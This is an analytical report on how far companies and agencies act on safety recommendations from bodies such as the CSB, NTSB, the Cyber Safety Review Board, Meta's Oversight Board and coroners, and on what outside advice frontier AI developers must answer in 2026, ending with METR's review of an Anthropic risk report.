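The grades depend heavily on what recipients submit. The CSB accepts documents such as revised procedures, photographs and outside audits as proof, and its staff visit only occasionally. An earlier version of the order required a periodic survey of major closed recommendations to see whether recipients were still following them. The 2024 version does not require this survey, but it directs staff to periodically analyse how effective closure has been.

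### How many recommendations recipients carry out

In November 2026 the CSB had issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent. Some of those closures record failures. The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* for January 2017 are more detailed:

| Status in January 2017 | Number | Share of all 788 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, action acceptable or better | 523 | 66% |
| Closed, no longer applicable | 44 | 6% |
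| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | 9 | 1% |
| Closed, unacceptable or no response | 23 | 3% |
| Open | 189 | 24% |

The CSB had closed 76 percent of its recommendations by then, but recipients had completed only about two thirds to its satisfaction. Few recommendations failed outright, partly because the CSB can keep one open for years when the recipient resists it.

For 2025, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports 67 closures as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, a success rate of 88 percent. That rate leaves out recommendations that are still open, so it is not the chance that a new one will succeed. The NTSB issued 131 recommendations that year. In 2019 ISHN, a trade magazine, reported that over the long run more than 80 percent of the board's recommendations had been acted upon favourably.

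Neither board's published totals separate recommendations to regulators from those to companies. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, a list of 2026 votes, includes 13 recommendations to companies. The CSB had closed six, all as acceptable or better. The other seven came from reports published in August and September 2026, and the CSB had not yet graded any replies to them. The list has no recommendations to federal regulators, so it can't be used to compare the two groups.

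Companies can often complete recommendations sooner than regulators because the CSB asks them to change one plant or one manual, while a regulator may have to write a national rule. The CSB says such national changes are its main focus, so a high overall completion rate could hide slow progress on the recommendations that matter most.

A recommendation can stay open for many years while the response to it is graded "acceptable". In 2003, the CSB asked the organisation behind the International Fire Code to revise it, and in 2026 the recommendation was still open with an acceptable response. *Aviation Recommendations*, kept by PHMSA, the transport regulator for pipelines and hazardous materials, lists an open recommendation on lithium batteries from January 2008 with the same grade.

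A company that ignores the CSB may face few consequences. Didion Milling's corn mill in Wisconsin exploded in 2017, killing five workers, and the CSB published its report in December 2023. In 2025 the CSB publicly criticised Didion for doing nothing about nine recommendations. Within about a month, Didion had told the CSB that it had carried them out or intended to, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2025). By the autumn of 2026, the CSB had closed at least two as completed.

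Publicity worked at Didion after letters had failed, but the CSB has had less success with Yenkin-Majestic, a paint manufacturer. The CSB complained in September 2025 that "multiple attempts" to get information about five recommendations had failed, according to Chemical Facility Security News. It could only grade the recommendations unacceptable and hope for "further dialogue".

### The pilots' failed flight tests

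In January 2005 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines to obtain records of any flight tests a pilot had failed before deciding whether to hire the pilot. The NTSB had investigated a 2003 accident in which a small airline's plane, flown by a pilot with a history of failed tests, came down in the sea off the Bahamas.

The FAA told airlines they could ask applicants for these records but did not require it. The recommendation was only that airlines look at the records, not that they reject anyone who had failed a test. Many good pilots have failed at least one.

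On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and a man in the house. The captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. He had failed several flight tests and had not told Colgan about all of them when he applied. Nobody can know whether the airline would have rejected him if it had seen his full record.

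A year later the NTSB published its accident report. The section *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report* grades the responses to the 2005 recommendation and at least five others issued between 2003 and 2007 as unacceptable. The NTSB closed four of the six and replaced them with new recommendations, but kept the 2005 recommendation open.

In August 2010, Congress passed an airline safety law that ordered the FAA to build a database of pilots' records, including failed tests, and required airlines to check it before hiring. The law also amended section 1135 to require a yearly report from the Secretary of Transportation on airline recommendations. If the Secretary misses a date given in an earlier reply, the report must explain why.

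The FAA then took more than a decade to finish the database. It missed Congress's 2017 deadline, published the final rule in 2021, and gave airlines until September 2024 to complete the change, almost 20 years after the recommendation.

The duty to respond had been in force throughout. Under it, the FAA wrote letters and the NTSB recorded its assessment of them, but no rule resulted. After the crash, though, Congress could use a remedy that the NTSB had already proposed and that the FAA had had four years to adopt.

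The Department of Transportation also seems to have given the NTSB's advice more attention in those years. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) reports that the department completed more of them in 2010 than in the last five years. The announcement does not show that the Colgan crash was the reason, but publicizing the completions suggests that the department expected others to track them.

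### The chemicals missing from OSHA's rule

OSHA's process safety management standard requires plants that hold large amounts of listed chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and control it. The list works well for substances that are toxic or flammable by themselves, but less well for *reactive hazards*, in which chemicals that may be fairly safe in storage become dangerous when mixed or overheated.

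In 2002 the CSB completed a study of 167 serious reactive chemical accidents since 1980, which had killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that federal process safety rules did not cover. That September the CSB recommended that OSHA extend its process safety standard to reactive hazards. OSHA had 180 days to reply.

EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that OSHA had not answered by 4 April, about two weeks after the deadline. It noted that OSHA and EPA had broken the law but were unlikely to be penalized. OSHA eventually replied without committing to the change, and the CSB graded the response unacceptable.

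More accidents followed. A runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people in December 2007, and an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 in April 2013. In December 2013 OSHA asked for public comments on possible changes to the standard, including wider coverage of reactive hazards, but it did not issue a final rule on the subject.

OSHA has a serious defence. Whether a chemical is reactive depends on what surrounds it and how hot it gets, so a rule needs a workable test for which plants it covers. OSHA also has many other dangers to deal with. In July 2013 the CSB held a meeting on OSHA's failure to act on CSB recommendations. Thomas Galassi, OSHA's head of enforcement, told the meeting that OSHA and its state partners regulate more than 8 million workplaces, where over 4,500 workers die each year (*Statement of Thomas Galassi*, 2013). In 2012, GAO found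 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard.

These reasons can explain a ten-year delay better than a 24-year one. In November 2026 the CSB still listed process safety management and reactive hazards among the safety changes it considers critical, which suggests that OSHA's standard still falls short of what the board asked for in 2002.

Smaller changes have come faster. In November 2024 a sugar-based ingredient decomposed in a reactor at Givaudan Sense Colour, a food-colouring plant in Kentucky, and the reactor burst, killing two workers. In its May 2026 report, the CSB asked a molasses company to add the decomposition temperature to its safety data sheets, and a trade association to warn its members. Both did so within months. Neither had a legal duty to reply, as the Secretary of Labor did in 2002, but the changes asked of them cost less, which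 probably mattered more than the legal duty.

### Advice before and after an accident

A recipient can dismiss a warning by arguing that the accident is too unlikely. The Energy Department made a version of this argument about the tritium plants, where the feared fire had never happened. After a crash or an explosion, the recipient can still dispute the cause or the remedy, but not whether such an accident is possible.

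Investigators can also name a particular fault, which NASA's panel could not do before the loss of Columbia. In September 2022 a seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB found that a small locking ring was missing from the mechanism controlling part of the tail. It asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, to make the ring single-use, warn operators about unapproved seals that made the mechanism harder to assemble, and write clearer instructions. The company did all three, and the NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026.

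The law also gives the CSB more power after an accident than before one. Its staff may enter a site where a release has caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. Congress authorised the CSB to study hazards before an accident, but did not give it a right of entry for those studies. The CSB's own rules also discourage it from issuing recommendations that lack a causal link to an incident.

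On 29 January 2025, a midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport killed 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport since October 2021. On 11 March it urgently recommended banning helicopters from part of a route whenever planes were using certain runways. The FAA, which had already restricted helicopters there temporarily, made restrictions permanent within days. The danger had been visible in the data for years, but the collision made it politically impossible to keep the route as it was.

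But a fatal accident alone does not ensure that a recommendation is adopted quickly. The advice that the FAA resisted in 2005 followed a 2003 crash off the Bahamas that killed two people and attracted little attention. The CSB's study of reactive chemicals followed accidents that killed many more, but these happened at separate plants over two decades, so Congress had no single disaster to respond to.

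An accident therefore seems to help most when it is large and recent and the remedy is specific and cheap. When the remedy is a new national rule, an accident may start the work but not sustain it for the years it takes. The Colgan law required the database rule, and a group of bereaved families kept pressing for it, but the FAA still took 11 years to write it.

Unlike an investigation, a warning before an accident can come in time to save the people concerned. The pilots' recommendation shows that a board's early warning can also be useful after an accident. The NTSB had put its advice and the FAA's inadequate answer on record before the Colgan crash, so both were available when Congress was ready to consider them. Such a record is a poor substitute for prevention, and it would be worth even less for a danger whose first serious accident might be catastrophic.

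### The attempts to abolish the chemical board

Five White House budget requests since 2017, all under President Trump, had sought to eliminate the CSB, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress had refused each time.

The fifth came in May 2025. The House Appropriations Committee responded by approving about $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board for fiscal year 2026, according to Safety+Health's *House committee approves bill with Chemical Safety Board funding*. The Senate initially proposed $14.4 million. In January 2026 both houses agreed on $14 million by large majorities.

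The President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 again included no money for the CSB. The White House argued that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, answered that those agencies mainly look for rule violations, while the CSB also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor maintenance.

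The CSB's work overlaps somewhat with OSHA's, since both may investigate the same explosion. But the heads of EPA and OSHA must also answer the CSB's recommendations. If Congress abolished the CSB and left its work to those two agencies, nobody would grade their replies or point out gaps in their rules. Earlier in 2026 the CSB had called the administration's plan to loosen EPA's accident-prevention rules "a significant step backwards".

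In May 2026 a House bill included $8 million for the CSB, a cut of $6 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Then, on 26 May, a chemical tank collapsed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington. The tank could hold 900,000 gallons and was about 90 percent full, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026).

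The CSB began to investigate, and eight days after the collapse the House Appropriations Committee restored the agency's budget to $14 million. The office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez (2026), who proposed the amendment, described it as full funding for the agency investigating the Longview accident. The accident at least made the committee act at once, but Congress might have restored the money later anyway, since it had also rejected a deep cut in January without a disaster of this size.

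The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) records the committee's figure as level funding. Congress had not agreed on a full-year budget as the new fiscal year approached, so on 1 September it cleared a stopgap bill that runs until 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The bill continues most funding at the 2026 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills on 16 November, leaving less than four weeks to settle the final amounts.

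At the start of December 2026, the CSB's budget was intact, but its funding was assured for only days. The nuclear board has funding but lacks a quorum, whereas the CSB must secure its funding from Congress every year while the White House keeps asking Congress to close it.

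## When the recipient is a private organisation

The Wisconsin corn mill that ignored the chemical board broke no law, because only certain federal officials have to answer the board's recommendations. Microsoft also had no legal duty to respond in 2024, when a government board recommended that it overhaul its security. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to answer the board that reviews its decisions about posts. In England and Wales, companies must by law answer a coroner who warns them that more people could die.

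### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers forged the digital tokens that show a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's system it also worked for government and business accounts.

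The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the summer 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online. President Biden ordered the board set up in 2021, on the model of the NTSB, and filled it with experts from government agencies and private companies. Unlike the NTSB, it could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) thanks Microsoft for its full cooperation, including long briefings and written answers. The board also interviewed Microsoft's competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle so it could compare their security with Microsoft's.

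Microsoft was less forthcoming about its own mistake. On 6 September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory when it fails. It then found no crash dump containing the key. In November it acknowledged to the board that its statement was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public statement. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its thinking would disclose privileged legal advice.

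The board kept asking, and Microsoft published a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report. The correction mattered to customers, who had believed for six months that Microsoft knew how it had lost the key. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material", and probably changed its mind because it knew the board was about to publish. The board therefore influenced the company before it made any recommendations.

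The report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion, which the State Department discovered using a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.

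The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and hold managers accountable for it. It also suggested that they consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It asked all cloud companies to replace keys frequently and automatically, store them in isolated systems, and stop charging extra for essential security logs.

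Another recommendation would have partly made up for the lack of a duty to respond. The board wanted CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, to ask the major cloud companies every year which of these practices they followed. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer.

### What Microsoft did

Microsoft gave its fullest public reply in Congress. Its president, Brad Smith, told the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all the recommendations that applied to it. The month before, Microsoft had announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals. In September 2024 it reported that it now stored its signing keys in specialised hardware and replaced them automatically, as the board had recommended.

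Some of the work had started before the board reported. Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative, which covers most of these changes, in November 2023. It had also recently stopped charging for some of the logs. Joyce (2024), a former board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security, but this was in early April 2024, too soon to judge what the company did with the recommendations.

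The change to executive pay is better evidence of the board's influence, because it came a month after the report and matches the call to hold leaders accountable. But Microsoft had other reasons to act. In January 2024 it had disclosed that another group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The Chinese hackers had also read the email of officials in the US government, which buys Microsoft's cloud services.

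Microsoft's progress is mostly self-reported. The cyber board could have checked it later, as the NTSB and the chemical board do when they grade a recipient's response, but the board had no members within a year of the report.

### The dismissal of the cyber board

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* reports that the memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board. The memo also removed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

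The cyber board was then investigating how another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies, but it never finished. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that senators including Mark Warner later urged the department to re-establish the board. A former Biden official who helped create the board wrote in Lawfare that the administration had appointed no new members but had kept the executive order establishing it, while repealing others on cybersecurity. The board therefore still formally existed and could return if the department chose new members.

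The nuclear board has also lost most of its members, but its powers are still in law, and anyone the Senate confirms will have them. The cyber board existed under an executive order, and no statute protected its members' terms, so a single memo was enough to remove them all. Microsoft kept its promises to Congress and its customers, but the board that knew most about whether those promises were adequate no longer had any members.

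### Rulings and recommendations at Meta

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018 amid public anger over privacy, hate speech and election disinformation. The board's members include academics, journalists and human rights experts. They choose a few cases from the hundreds of thousands of appeals users submit each year, and decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up.

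Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings, according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In these rulings the board has more power than any American safety board, because its decision replaces the company's. But each ruling concerns particular content, and users post billions of items a day on Meta's platforms.

The board makes recommendations about Meta's rules and enforcement to change how the company treats other posts. These recommendations follow the advise-and-respond model. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* says that they do not bind the company, but that it will answer each one publicly within 60 days. The page lists every recommendation with the date of Meta's answer, its decision and whether the work is complete.

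Some recommendations have led to measurable changes. In May 2024 Meta began labelling images, audio and video made or altered with AI, after the board recommended this in a case about an altered video of President Biden. The board also persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when people used it about someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. Among posts with more than 50,000 views, the board's own analysts then found 19.5 percent more daily posts containing the word. Events in the news may explain part of the increase, because the analysts compared two different periods.

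### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) classifies 315 recommendations by what Meta had shown it had done by 18 August 2025. The board counts a recommendation as implemented only if Meta provides proof. The percentages below are shares of the 315 recommendations.

| Oversight Board's assessment, August 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
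| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left the recommendation out of its answer or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The board could therefore confirm at least partial implementation for about a third. Yet the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, says Meta has "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The share is that high only if it includes unfinished work and changes for which Meta has published no proof.

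Meta's own headline figure is even more generous. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility" of 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes recommendations Meta had agreed only to explore, not to carry out. A more detailed appendix covers 89 recommendations that Meta reported on for the second half of 2025. It had completed 21 of them, was working on 49 and classed 17 as long-term. It planned no further updates on the other two.

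In its more recent answers, Meta has seldom refused a recommendation or agreed to it in full. On 7 August 2026, its list had 24 answers dated that year. Meta had agreed to carry out four recommendations in full and 11 in part, was still assessing three, and had refused two. It said it was already doing the other four. It had marked three of the 24 as complete.

Meta answers "in part" when it agrees with the overall aim of a recommendation and does some related work, so the label can mean very little. A recipient that chooses its own categories can therefore skip what the board proposed without the embarrassment of explaining a refusal. The Oversight Board identifies some of these cases in its own category for answers that omit or reframe its advice. The category had 26 entries in August 2025, ten more than in the previous annual report.

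Meta can also meet its deadline without deciding anything. In April 2025 the board recommended that it remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules on hateful conduct. Meta answered on 20 June that it was assessing feasibility, and it still listed the recommendation that way in August 2026. Deleting one word is technically easy, so Meta is probably hesitating over whether it wants to.

### A refusal about AI-generated content

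One of the two refusals in 2026 concerned the rules for content made with AI. The board had recommended that Meta create a separate community standard for this content, covering labels, users' duty to disclose that they had used AI, and records of where an image or video came from. This would have put scattered requirements in one place, where users could read them and the board could hold Meta to them. Meta answered "No Further Action" on 8 May 2026.

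On the same day, Meta partly accepted several related recommendations, including one to attach invisible watermarks and records of origin to everything its own AI tools produce. It also said it would consider publishing the penalties for users who fail to disclose AI content. So Meta was willing to improve its labelling technology, but not to write the separate rule that outsiders could use to judge its labelling.

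### Meta's money and Meta's rules

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It cannot take back money it has committed, even if it dislikes a decision, but it can give less next time. In 2024 Meta added $30 million, enough to fund the board through 2027. The board made what it called targeted budget cuts that year.

The funding has not kept the board from criticising Meta in public. On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections, including restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula. It also said that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work succeeds. The board had called for such measures in June 2023, after Brazil's October 2022 presidential election, and the delay of more than three years suggests that Meta could tolerate the criticism.

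Meta's control of the rules limits the board more than Meta's funding does. The board judges posts against Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, and Meta can rewrite the policies at any time. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States. It did not consult the board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that the board responded in April with 17 recommendations about the overhaul.

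After replacing American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, Meta did ask the board for advice about expanding the system abroad. A note appears when contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* shows that the company asked which countries it should leave out and how to weigh the reasons for doing so. Meta largely took the expansion itself for granted in this request.

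The board answered on 26 March 2026. It warned that notes could contribute to harm in places with repressive governments, violent political divisions or organised disinformation. It asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria and how it applied them to each country. Meta replied on 5 June, 71 days later, that it would partly implement this request. It promised to update the board and discuss what the reports should contain.

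By 10 September, Meta had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said some of them had the risks it had described, and that it had not yet received the first report. It credited Meta with testing before a wider launch, as the board had advised. But Meta also said it wanted Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board urged Meta to keep the fact-checkers, partly because note writers often rely on their work.

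In its five-year report the board acknowledged that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It had hoped other social media companies would set up similar oversight or join its own, but none had.

### Coroners' warnings in England and Wales

Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds a risk that other people will die in the same way, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to report it to someone with the power to act. The recipient can be a hospital, a government department or a private company. Regulations that took effect in 2013 give the recipient 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it plans to do nothing.

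Meta has received these reports too. In 2022 the coroner Andrew Walker held an inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. He concluded that such material had contributed to her death, and sent a report to the government, Meta and other social media companies. One of his concerns was that the platforms did not separate children from adults.

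A coroner's report is usually less specific than the other boards' recommendations. It describes the danger and leaves the recipient to choose the remedy, since an inquest into one death may provide little evidence about what would work across an industry. The coroner also cannot enforce the duty to reply, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring it.

In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, France, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many recipients reply to coroners' reports. They used a program to collect 3,897 reports from the judiciary's website, dated from July 2013 to February 2022, and identified 704 in which a medicine or an illegal drug had caused or contributed to a death. Many of these reports went to several recipients, so the researchers expected 1,245 replies. The website had 615 of them, or 49 percent.

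Dernie and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales*, examined the opioid deaths in the same collection and found a response rate of 47 percent. The two studies overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The true reply rate may be higher than either figure, because the Chief Coroner, who leads the coroner system, does not have to publish replies, and some may have been lost before they reached the website. The studies also cannot show how companies in particular behave, because coroners sent about half of the concerns about opioids to the National Health Service. But if half the replies are not public, families and other hospitals cannot learn from them, even if they were written. The Chief Coroner now publishes a list of recipients who have not replied.

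### A law, a promise and no duty at all

| | Microsoft | Meta | Recipients of coroners' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty to respond | None | Meta's own commitment | Act of Parliament and regulations |
| Deadline | None | 60 days | 56 days, unless extended |
| Public replies | Accepted responsibility before Congress | All 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, by Meta's count | 49% of expected replies in the study of medicines |
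| Who checks afterwards | The cyber board has had no members since January 2025 | The Oversight Board | Nobody has a duty to check the promised action |

The recipients with a legal duty to reply have the worst record of published replies, but this doesn't show that the law discourages replies, because the recipients differ in other ways. Meta created its own adviser, hears from it constantly and has staff to answer it, whereas a care home or a small manufacturer may receive one coroner's report in its history. Microsoft's reply is a single case, in which a congressional committee was waiting for an answer and the victims included members of the cabinet and Congress. The paint manufacturer Yenkin-Majestic was under no such pressure and, like the corn mill, left the chemical board without answers.

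The comparison suggests that a legal duty to reply is not enough if nobody pursues missing replies. Coroners move on to the next death without following up. The Oversight Board cannot punish Meta, but it records what happened to every recommendation, and Meta knows the Board will ask again.

A statutory duty to respond has advantages over a voluntary promise, even if the promise produces a high reply rate. Meta can narrow or end its own promise, and it counts a reply that postpones the decision indefinitely as an answer. The coroners' regulations require a recipient to give either a timetable for action or a reason for doing nothing. They also apply to companies that have not volunteered, such as Pinterest, which has not joined the Oversight Board but could not opt out of receiving Walker's report.

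## What outside advice frontier AI developers and regulators must answer in 2026

The coroners' rules can already apply to AI companies. If an inquest linked a chatbot to a death and the coroner saw a risk of further deaths, the developer would have 56 days to reply. That duty begins only after somebody has died. By December 2026, California, New York, the European Union and the US government had all adopted rules or procedures for frontier AI developers, but none required a developer, or the agency overseeing it, to answer an outside body's safety recommendations in public.

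| | Status | Who reviews | What the developer provides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general enforces | A safety framework, a report before each release, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The framework, with redactions, and the release reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same framework and release reports, plus incident reports | Much the same as in California |
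| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission's AI Office, with a scientific panel | Risk assessments, and incident reports "without undue delay" | At most a summary, under the code of practice |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | National security agencies | Access to a model up to 30 days before release | Very little, because the testing framework is secret |

### State laws

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, according to the California Legislature's text. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that, before releasing a model, a developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators. So a company has to say that an outside firm tested its model, but not what the firm recommended or how the company responded.

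According to Brookings, California's attorney general may impose civil penalties. The nuclear board has no such penalties to enforce its deadlines. But California's penalties are for breaking the law, and ignoring an evaluator's advice does not break it.

The law might still make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. A developer must implement the framework it publishes, so a company whose framework promised to answer its evaluators within 60 days could perhaps face penalties if it didn't. But the company could drop the promise at the next yearly update.

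California legislators considered amendments that would have required annual third-party audits of developers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business, but the final law left them out. The audits would have checked only whether a company was following its own safety protocols, so an auditor who thought the protocols were weak would have had no formal way to say so.

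*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that members of the public, as well as developers, will be able to report serious incidents to the new state office. Outsiders who report an incident will have no right to an answer. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could try to add a duty to respond without new legislation.

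### Europe's scientific panel

The EU's arrangement looks more like an advisory board. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, make the company restrict or withdraw it.

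However, Article 90 only permits the AI Office to act on an alert. It sets no deadline for deciding what to do and doesn't require the office to publish a reply to the panel. The official who receives the American nuclear board's recommendations has to answer them. The AI Office has far more power over companies than the nuclear board has over anyone, but it can let an alert from Europe's panel lapse without a public explanation.

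The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have outside evaluators assess their riskiest models. The companies send the full results to the AI Office, so the public may never learn what an evaluator advised.

### The secret American framework

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary procedure for developers to show national security agencies their most cyber-capable models before release. The order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

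Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their deadline of 1 August and then refused to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had seen a preview that mostly left out open-source developers, and a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published.

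Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which disclosed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). By early November the White House's cyber office had declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

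Some of this secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers, or help a developer train a model to pass them. But the public cannot tell whether the agencies make any safety recommendations, let alone whether companies follow them. The Energy Secretary has to answer the nuclear board even when the subject is classified.

In late September six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,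 Safety Promises*. Even a binding duty to hire an auditor would not require companies to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

### METR's review of a staff survey

Anthropic has let outsiders publicly review its safety arguments since before the accord. It publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publishes reviews of those reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, was the first.

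The review METR published on 8 May 2026 shows how the arrangement works. Anthropic had argued in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. One fear is that a model able to do AI researchers' work would speed up the development of even stronger models. Opus 4.6 was already too capable for most of Anthropic's tests to measure this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

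The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that the other 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up conversation.

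METR also criticised the survey's wording. Employees could see from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model fell into a higher-risk category, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Contacting only the people who had given worrying answers could also have nudged the result downwards, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

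A bigger problem with the argument was that Anthropic had considered only whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who only stated whether the model was safe would have missed this weakness in the method, and it would have carried over to the next, more capable model.

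### What Anthropic was expected to change

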